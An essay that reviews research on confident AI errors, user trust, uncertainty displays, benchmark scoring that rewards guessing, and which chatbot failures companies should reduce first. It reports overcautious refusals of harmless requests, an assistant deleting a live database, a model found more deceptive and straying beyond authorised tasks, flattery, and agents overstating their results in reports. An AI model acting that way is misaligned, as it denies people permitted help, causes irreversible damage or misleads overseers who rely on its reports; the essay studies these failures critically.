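A single confident error had no significant effect on participants' bets (p = 0.24), but after five, bets did not recover by the end of the session. Participants' judgement recovered better than their trust. Those who saw nine confident errors judged the AI correctly 72% of the time up to question 40 and 84% after that, but they raised their bets by only 0.2 cents. In another experiment, confident errors on mathematics questions also reduced bets on trivia questions, and vice versa, though by less than they reduced bets on the same subject.

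The comparison with the control group isn't quite fair. Over questions 11 to 15, the control group would have seen one or two errors on average instead of five, so some of the lost trust may be a reaction to the number of errors. A better comparison group would have seen five wrong answers with low stated confidence.

Still, the number of errors can't be the whole explanation. Dhuliawala and colleagues showed a third group five right answers with a confidence of only 10–40%. This group saw fewer errors than the control group but still bet less, though the drop was smaller than after confident errors. They earned 4.2 cents per question, almost as little as the group that saw the confident errors. Overconfidence and underconfidence both seem to do harm, so a company that made its AI hedge on everything would also lose trust.

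*Are you sure about that?* (Capiola, Harris and colleagues, 2025) varied accuracy and confidence separately. Each participant classified images with the help of several models. In most cases, participants trusted the confident but inaccurate models least, and worked more slowly and made more mistakes with them. This agrees with the witness experiments and suggests that an inaccurate AI can keep more of its users' trust by showing low confidence. Showing low confidence when it was warranted also helped users do the task in *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, where 130 participants performed better with a model whose confidence tracked its accuracy than with one that was always highly confident.

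Even when an AI flags all its errors, some users don't believe the flags. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, had 130 people supervise a model that labelled pictures of cats and dogs. In each round, participants had 18 seconds to check 15 pictures, five of them mislabelled. A yellow border marked every wrong label as low-confidence. One group saw errors on cats and dogs, while the other saw errors on animals the model had never learned to recognise, such as squirrels.

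The first group corrected 4.6 of the five errors per round and the second corrected 4.3, and the two groups were about equally willing to rely on the model. Some participants trusted it because it flagged its mistakes, but others still checked every picture, and one complained that this "defeats the purpose of the algorithm". Their caution was reasonable after only five rounds, but it meant the flags saved them little work. Neither group saw a confident error, so the experiment can't show how much trust the flags preserved.

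### Warnings, uncertainty displays and apologies

A company can try to limit the harm from confident errors by warning users, but a warning that only makes people less trusting is a poor remedy. Suppose a user accepts 90 of an AI's 100 answers without checking, and 72 of those are right and 18 are wrong. After a warning, the user accepts only 70 but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The user then accepts 4 fewer wrong answers, but also 16 fewer right ones. A user who learned to spot errors could reject the same 4 wrong answers without rejecting any right ones.

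Most chatbots carry a notice such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of notice with more detailed warnings in a preregistered experiment on health information. The experiment had 500 participants in five groups. One group saw only the generic notice, and the other four read a series of cards about specific risks. Some groups' cards were about health, and some also explained why language models go wrong. All participants then looked at the same five sample chatbot conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

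The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations compared with the generic notice, and the health-specific cards lowered it most. Trust fell furthest among people who knew little about AI, which is encouraging, because without the cards these people trusted it more than others did. Participants as a whole did not become more confident about when to rely on AI, although people who knew more about AI did, and those who dislike analytical thinking became less confident. The researchers did not test whether participants could pick out a wrong answer, so the cards may not have made them any better at spotting errors. The experiment also can't show whether the generic notice has any effect, since every group saw a warning.

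A more precise warning would show users which part of an answer is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions. They had help from a language model that got four of the eight right. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, one saw a single score for the whole answer, one saw a score for each step in the reasoning, and one saw red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain.

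The word-level display made participants agree with the AI more often, the opposite of its intended effect. One possible reason is that the shading reflected how likely the model was to choose each word, and a model can assign a high probability to words that make a false claim. Participants may have taken unshaded text as verified. The step-by-step scores didn't increase agreement, but participants who saw them did fewer web searches and followed fewer links, so they seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking. Both these scores and the single score made participants less sure of their own answers. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

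These displays may have failed because their information was poor. The researchers deliberately used ordinary methods of estimating uncertainty, which often assign high confidence to wrong answers, and displaying that confidence can't help users find the error. Simple phrases look more promising. The matched wording that Steyvers and colleagues analysed helped people recognise wrong answers, and the first-person hedges that Kim and colleagues tested made people rely less on wrong medical answers. But the first result comes from a simulation, and the second from hedges placed at random, so well-matched phrases still need a live test.

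Apologies come too late to help users spot the error. In the chatbot experiment in *Who's Sorry Now*, participants compared apologies in three stories about a woman called Alice. In one, a chatbot recommended nursing or teaching to her because she was a woman. In another, it got the time of a reservation wrong, and in the third it cited an article that did not exist. Participants generally preferred apologies that gave an explanation, but after the biased advice they preferred one that acknowledged how Alice might feel.

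In all three stories, Alice noticed the error herself and complained before the chatbot apologised. The researchers chose errors that a user could plausibly detect, and they measured which apology people preferred, but not whether people became better at spotting the next error. An explanation such as "I sometimes invent references" might well help people do that. If a chatbot corrected itself before anyone complained, the correction would also reach users in Alice's position who never looked up the article.

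### How often users find out

When people can't easily check an adviser, confidence is an advantage again. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, found that accurate advisers gained from showing confidence, while confident but inaccurate ones had low credibility. But when feedback was unavailable or hard to get, participants relied on confidence. *Unconvinced but Persuaded* (Sah and MacCoun, 2011) argues that people care more about whether an adviser's confidence is justified than about the confidence itself, but drop this standard when it becomes hard to apply. Users who say they hate confident errors may therefore still prefer the more confident chatbot because checking is a nuisance. The participants who were more satisfied with false answers than with abstentions were in a similar position, since nobody told them which answers were false.

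An exploratory analysis in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) suggests that people who learn how an AI's predictions turned out generally come to trust it more, as they see that it is usually accurate. But their trust drops just after they follow a prediction that turns out worse than their own would have been.

Whether confident errors reduce acceptance therefore depends on how many of them users discover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI gains one point of trust for each answer by sounding sure, unless the user discovers that the answer is wrong, in which case it loses 20 points. An AI that is wrong 20% of the time would gain trust overall by always sounding sure if users discovered fewer than about 24% of its errors. If it were wrong only 5% of the time, it would gain trust as long as they discovered fewer than about 95%. These thresholds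 would be lower if a discovered error reduced trust more, as it might in medicine.

The laboratory experiments can't show how often users discover errors in everyday use, because the researchers decided when participants learned the truth. Dhuliawala and colleagues revealed it after every answer, so participants learned of errors immediately, as users do when a chatbot's code crashes on its first run. A student may never discover that a date in an essay is wrong, and a user who learns months later that some tax advice was wrong may not remember how sure the chatbot sounded. Surveys don't help much either, since people can only report the errors they noticed.

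A chatbot company could measure how often users discover its errors from its own records, with their consent. Experts would grade a random sample of answers and record whether each wrong one included a hedge. If 5% of answers were wrong, they would have to grade about 20,000 to find 1,000 errors, enough to estimate the discovery rate to within about 3 percentage points. The company would then look for signs that the user had noticed the error, such as a complaint or a correction. Many people discover an error after they close the chat, so the company would also have to ask users a few weeks later whether they had checked the answer and what they found. It should ask users who got right answers the same questions, so that the survey doesn't reveal which answers were wrong.

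After the survey, the company could tell a random half of the users who got a wrong answer that it was wrong, and tell the other half a month later. It should correct anything dangerous immediately. With about 2,900 users in each half, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77% in the share still using the chatbot at the end of the month. A larger sample would let it compare confident errors with hedged ones. If people judge AI by the kind of error it makes, users who were told of a confident error should be more likely to leave than those told of a hedged one. Among users not yet told, those who got a confident error should be no more likely to leave than those who got a hedged one.

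## Which failures AI companies should reduce first

A company would still have to decide which errors to reduce first even if it knew how often users discovered each kind. It could start with the failures that users dislike most, those that do the most harm, or those that users are least able to detect. These criteria often lead to different choices, because people complain only about failures they notice, and many of those do little harm.

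### The case for each rule

The best reason to start with the failures users dislike is that users know what they need from a product better than its developers do. Complaints are cheap to collect, come from real use and reveal problems that developers didn't think to test for. For example, someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer program and gets a refusal knows immediately that the request was harmless, but a crude safety test might count this over-refusal as a success. A company that ignores such complaints may also lose its customers to a less careful competitor, in which case its caution no longer protects them.

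One reason to reduce harmful errors first is that the people they harm are not always the users. *New sources of inaccuracy* gives the example of OpenAI's speech-to-text program, Whisper, which fabricated misleading content in transcripts of medical conversations. A patient with an invented sentence in their record may never have heard of Whisper, so they can't complain about it. The same kind of error can be harmless elsewhere. In Fortune (2023), the president of Jasper AI, whose product helps marketing firms write pitches, called hallucinations "an added bonus" because they gave customers new ideas.

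However, a company that follows this rule has to estimate harm it mostly never sees, and has an incentive to underestimate it. It may also overlook the harm that refusals can do. Someone who can't get a chatbot to list the warning signs of a stroke may be worse off than someone who gets a slightly inaccurate list.

The argument for starting with undetected failures is that users can't protect themselves from them. Users can rephrase a request that a chatbot refuses, or redo a sum that is obviously wrong, but often only the company can do anything about an error that looks right. Companies already have a commercial reason to fix errors that customers see. Undetected failures may also become a bigger problem as AI improves. The linguist Emily Bender told Fortune that even if developers make language models right more often, the remaining failures will probably be obscure and harder for readers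 to notice.

But plenty of undetected errors don't matter, such as a wrong middle name in an answer about a minor actor. And noticing an error only helps if people notice it in time. When Replit's assistant deleted a live database, the error was obvious, but only after the deletion had done its damage.

### Where the rules conflict

The table uses invented figures for 10,000 tasks to show how much the rules can differ. It measures harm by the time that users or other people lose.

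| Failure | Number | Noticed by users | Minutes lost if noticed | Minutes lost if not | Total hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident error | 300 | 75 | 2 | 30 | 115 |
| Over-refusal | 400 | 400 | 3 | – | 20 |
| Flattery | 500 | 50 | 1 | 5 | 38 |
| Easy-task failure | 200 | 180 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Agent overstates its results | 50 | 5 | 10 | 200 | 151 |

If users complain about every failure they notice, the company will receive 400 complaints about over-refusal and 5 about overstated results, even though overstated results waste more than seven times as much time. A company trying to reduce the number of undetected failures would start with flattery, which accounts for 450 of them. Each criterion therefore puts a different failure first. Other figures would give other rankings, but complaints will be a poor guide to harm whenever the failures users miss do much more damage than the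 ones they notice.

The order of work should depend on how easy each failure is to fix as well as on the total harm it causes. If a company could halve over-refusals in a week but needed a year to halve overstated results, a week spent on over-refusals would save 10 hours per 10,000 tasks and a week spent on overstated results only about 1.5, so it should fix over-refusals first. Kalai and colleagues point out that a company can stop a chatbot from starting too many answers with "Certainly" without affecting its scores on other tests. Confident errors are harder to reduce, because a model that guesses less often gets fewer answers right.

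A sensible company would therefore first fix the failures where its effort reduces harm the most, and count a failure as more harmful if users are unlikely to notice it in time. Complaints would still be useful as evidence of harm and of which customers might leave.

Complaints are a limited guide to which failures to reduce first, because what users seem to dislike depends on how a company asks them. In Anthropic's interviews, about as many people complained that AI flattered them as complained that it was too restricted. But *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues suggesting that people tend to rate answers that match their expectations above more accurate ones. A company that relied on interviews would treat flattery and excessive restriction as about equally urgent, while one that relied on ratings might make flattery worse.

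Failures on easy tasks can be useful warnings. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. This error does little damage, and users can learn from it that a model that writes fluently may still fail at simple things. If the company trained the model on that one question, users would lose the warning but the weakness would remain. Improving the underlying ability would be better. DeepSeek's R1, which works through problems step by step, spells the word out and counts correctly.

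### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

Companies use tests to decide which models to release, so they are unlikely to reduce confident errors much while their main tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues show why this happens with a short calculation. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly. The test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts *c* points for a wrong answer. Abstaining earns 0, and answering earns on average

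*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

If wrong answers cost nothing, *c* is 0 and answering earns *p*. The model should then guess even if it has only one chance in a thousand of being right, because it can't do worse than by abstaining. With a penalty, answering pays only when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). Someone who wants models to answer only when their chance of being right exceeds a threshold *t* can set that fraction equal to *t* and solve for the penalty:

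*c* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the 75% penalty as 2.) At the 75% threshold, a model that is exactly 75% sure gains 0.75 points on average from right answers and loses 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 from wrong ones, so it has the same expected score whether it answers or abstains.

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and a withheld answer scores zero. System A answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right and 20 wrong, so it scores 80 − 20*c*. System B withholds 15 doubtful answers and gets 76 right and 9 wrong, so it scores 76 − 9*c*.

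| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80 | 76 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 67 |
| 3 | 75% | 20 | 49 |
| 9 | 90% | −100 | −5 |

System B scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 0.36, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 27%. Of the 15 answers B withheld, 4 (27%) would have been right, so withholding them raises its score whenever the threshold is above 27%. At a penalty of 9, even B would do better to answer nothing, and it would have to withhold more of its doubtful answers to earn a positive score.

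Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers on a scale, but its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could score lower than a "fair" answer containing hallucinations. The researchers argue that adding more tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests still reward guessing. They would prefer the main tests to state a penalty for wrong answers in their instructions, as some human exams do.

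*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026, shows how much right-or-wrong grading discourages caution. Its experiment tested four leading models of the time on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, then tested a simple way to reduce their errors. Each model answered every question twice and checked whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows the results per 100 questions. The last column gives the penalty above which the double-check improved the model's score.

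| Model | Right and wrong, normally | Right and wrong, with double-check | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 28 | 61, 9 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 49, 44 | 42, 14 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49, 47 | 36, 15 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 30 | 34, 20 | 0.30 |

(The wrong answers and penalties are calculated from rounded scores.)

The double-check removed between a third and two thirds of each model's errors, but it lowers all four models' scores on a test that counts only right answers. The wrong-answer penalties at which the double-check becomes worthwhile are close to System B's 0.36, so most people who lose at least half as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would be better off with the more cautious version.

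Stating the scoring rule in the instructions helped, but not enough. With a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the double-check, even with the rule stated, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

### User ratings as a reward

Companies also train models on people's judgements of their answers. The satisfaction ratings that Nahar and colleagues collected for correct answers, false answers and abstentions show what could go wrong. When abstentions were rare and came without a reason, the average ratings were 3.75 for correct answers, 2.98 for false ones and 1.23 for abstentions. If a company used these ratings as the reward in training, an answer with a probability *p* of being right would earn on average

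3.75*p* + 2.98(1 − *p*) = 2.98 + 0.77*p*

The reward for answering is at least 2.98, even when the answer is certain to be wrong (*p* = 0). The reward for abstaining is 1.23, or 1.91 if a reason is given, so answering always has the higher reward.

These ratings are worse than right-or-wrong grading, which gives a wrong answer no more credit than "I don't know". If an abstention scored 0 and a correct answer scored 1, a false answer would score 0.69. The ratings also give a model only a weak incentive to be right, since it would gain 1.75 rating points by replacing an abstention with a false answer and only 0.77 more by making the answer true.

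Nahar and colleagues' participants didn't know which answers were false, but telling a company's raters might not be enough to solve the problem. Suppose raters gave every false answer the lowest possible rating of 1, while correct answers and explained abstentions kept their ratings of 3.77 and 1.91. Abstaining would then have a higher expected rating than answering only when the chance of being right was below 33%. To raise that threshold to 75%, the company would have to add more than a point to the raters' scores for abstentions, bringing them to about 3.1.

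There are good reasons not to apply this calculation directly to real chatbots. Companies usually ask people to compare answers to the same question, and a rater who sees a doubtful claim next to an "I don't know" might look up the claim. The participants also had no stake in the questions. Abstentions made little difference to their ratings of the chatbot as a whole, so a company that trained on ratings of whole conversations might reward its models less for guessing.

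Companies also don't rely only on what users like. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions, and it is unlikely to have learned this from ratings like these. The calculation is still a reason for companies not to use users' ratings on factual questions, or to correct them with the judgement of somebody who knows the answer. The same applies to tone, since Nahar and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that people were more satisfied with answers when they thought the AI was more confident.

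### Whether users would leave an AI that abstains

Writing in *The Conversation* in September 2025, Wei Xing objected that users would abandon a chatbot that often said "I don't know". If so, a company that followed Kalai and colleagues' advice could lose most of its customers to a competitor whose chatbot guessed.

The evidence for this is mixed. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a chatbot decline to answer, with an explanation, in two of 18 responses rated the responses 3.21 on average, compared with 3.38 in the group that saw no abstentions (p = 0.049). That is a small loss for a chatbot that failed to answer 11% of ordinary questions. Nahar and colleagues also cite a study by Papenmeier and colleagues (2023), in which people thought a system that withheld uncertain predictions was as competent and trustworthy as one that always made a prediction. But neither result shows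 what people would do after months of use if they could easily switch to a competitor.

Xing is surely right about extreme cases. Nahar and colleagues mention a test in which a version of Llama, Meta's language model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but wrongly declined to answer 57% of the answerable questions. Few people would keep using such a chatbot for general questions.

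A company could require more certainty only for questions where mistakes would do serious harm. In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 questions are about things like drug doses, and a model abstains on 25% of questions at a 90% confidence threshold but on only 2% at a low threshold. Using the high threshold for every question would produce 250 abstentions, while using it for the 50 risky questions and the low threshold for the rest would produce about 32. The company could also have the model give a reason for each abstention, but in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, reasons helped only when abstentions were rare.

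This solution depends on the model identifying which questions are risky, since users rarely say how sure they need it to be. It also depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to whether it is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to answer questions and state their confidence, and later decide whether to show each answer to a user or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

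In four of the models, stated confidence discriminated between right and wrong answers at only 0.51 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. A company that tells a model to answer only when it is 90% sure may therefore get an error rate very different from the 10% or less it expects. It should use the assigned probabilities where it can, and test the model on questions with known answers to see how often it is right above the threshold.

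The most attractive reply to Xing is that a model can often give a partial answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast two answers to a question about a date, "September 30" and "Sometime in autumn". The vaguer one is much more likely to be true and may be all the user needs. Suppose a test gives one point for the exact date and half a point for the correct season, and deducts 3 points for a wrong answer. A model that is 90% sure of the season earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.15 points on average by naming it, which is better than the zero it would get for not answering. If it has a 5% chance of guessing the exact date, it loses 2.8 points on average by trying. Such an answer also makes it obvious what is missing, unlike the partial compliance in the experiment on safety refusals.

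### What companies publish and test

The companies' published rules mostly match the position of Kalai and colleagues. In its post about their paper, OpenAI says that errors are worse than abstentions. It cites its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, which says it is better to express uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card (the testing report published with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's definition of honesty includes not guessing when confidence is low. According to the notes, this model did better than any earlier Claude on nearly every measure of honesty.

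Companies have also made progress on over-refusal. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. Simply making a model more or less willing to answer would improve one of these at the expense of the other, so OpenAI must have made the model better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. This kind of improvement is preferable under all three rules. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

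Some tests now separate wrong answers from abstentions, but people don't always report both. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that gives as many correct answers and as few wrong ones as possible. Yet *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* notes that people often use accuracy alone as the main result of SimpleQA.

Artificial Analysis deducts a point for each wrong answer on its AA-Omniscience test, and the results seem to show a real improvement. Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of nearly 90%, which by the test's definition means about 38 wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-6 Astra gave about 19 and was also more accurate, so OpenAI seems to have halved wrong answers within five months, though changes to the test may explain some of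 the difference.

Which model scores best still depends on the size of the penalty. GPT-6 Astra is more accurate than Google's Gemini 4 Argon and almost level with it at a penalty of 1, but at a penalty of 3, Argon would lead by about 26 to 6. This comparison is slightly unfair to both models, because their instructions didn't mention a penalty of 3 and they might have abstained more if they had. A hospital should still give this result more weight than accuracy.

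A test can also go wrong by rewarding only caution. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". The share of answers that treated the species as real ranged from 0.5% to 92%. The small gpt-5-nano did best, ahead of the much more capable gpt-5, so the ability to abstain doesn't simply increase with general ability. But a model that answered "NA" to everything would have got a perfect score. To detect over-refusal, the test would also have to include real species and deduct marks for failing to answer.

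Companies sometimes act on failures that customers might never have complained about. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Users who didn't notice they were being deceived wouldn't have complained about it, so satisfaction ratings could easily have favoured releasing the model.

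### Agents that overstate their results

AI agents' overstated results deserve more attention than tests of factual questions give them. People who give an agent a long task often read only its final report. If the report is exaggerated, they may base further work on a result that doesn't exist.

This happens even with advanced models. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human-made one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. Epoch could check the write-ups against the measured gains, but a manager with only the write-up would probably have thought the project went much better than it did.

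Advice can overstate the evidence too, especially when a user wants a recommendation. Okumura gave four models six scenarios about companies that had adopted AI. In each, the data showed a correlation but could not establish causation. The models pointed this out in 92–100% of their answers to academic questions, but in only 7–18% of their answers to practical ones. Only one of the 200 answers to prompts that asked for concrete recommendations or reasons contained the warning.

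Without a warning, a company could spend a lot of money on a policy that does nothing. Still, leaving out a warning is a milder fault than inventing a result, and some of these users might not have wanted a lecture on statistics. The models clearly contained the relevant knowledge, because a one-sentence request to reconsider the judgement in terms of cause and effect restored the warning in 71–100% of cases. An AI company could add this request automatically when a user asks for advice based on data. This would be inexpensive and would correct a failure that few users would notice.

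Overstated reports of completed work are harder to fix, but a company can check many of them more easily than its customers can. If an agent reports that a program passed all its tests, the company can compare the report with its record of the agent's actions, or run the tests again. It could check a random sample of tasks and publish the share of reports that overstated the agent's work. If the true share was about 5%, a sample of 1,800 reports would be enough to estimate it to within one percentage point. Customers could then compare agents on a failure that they would struggle to detect themselves.
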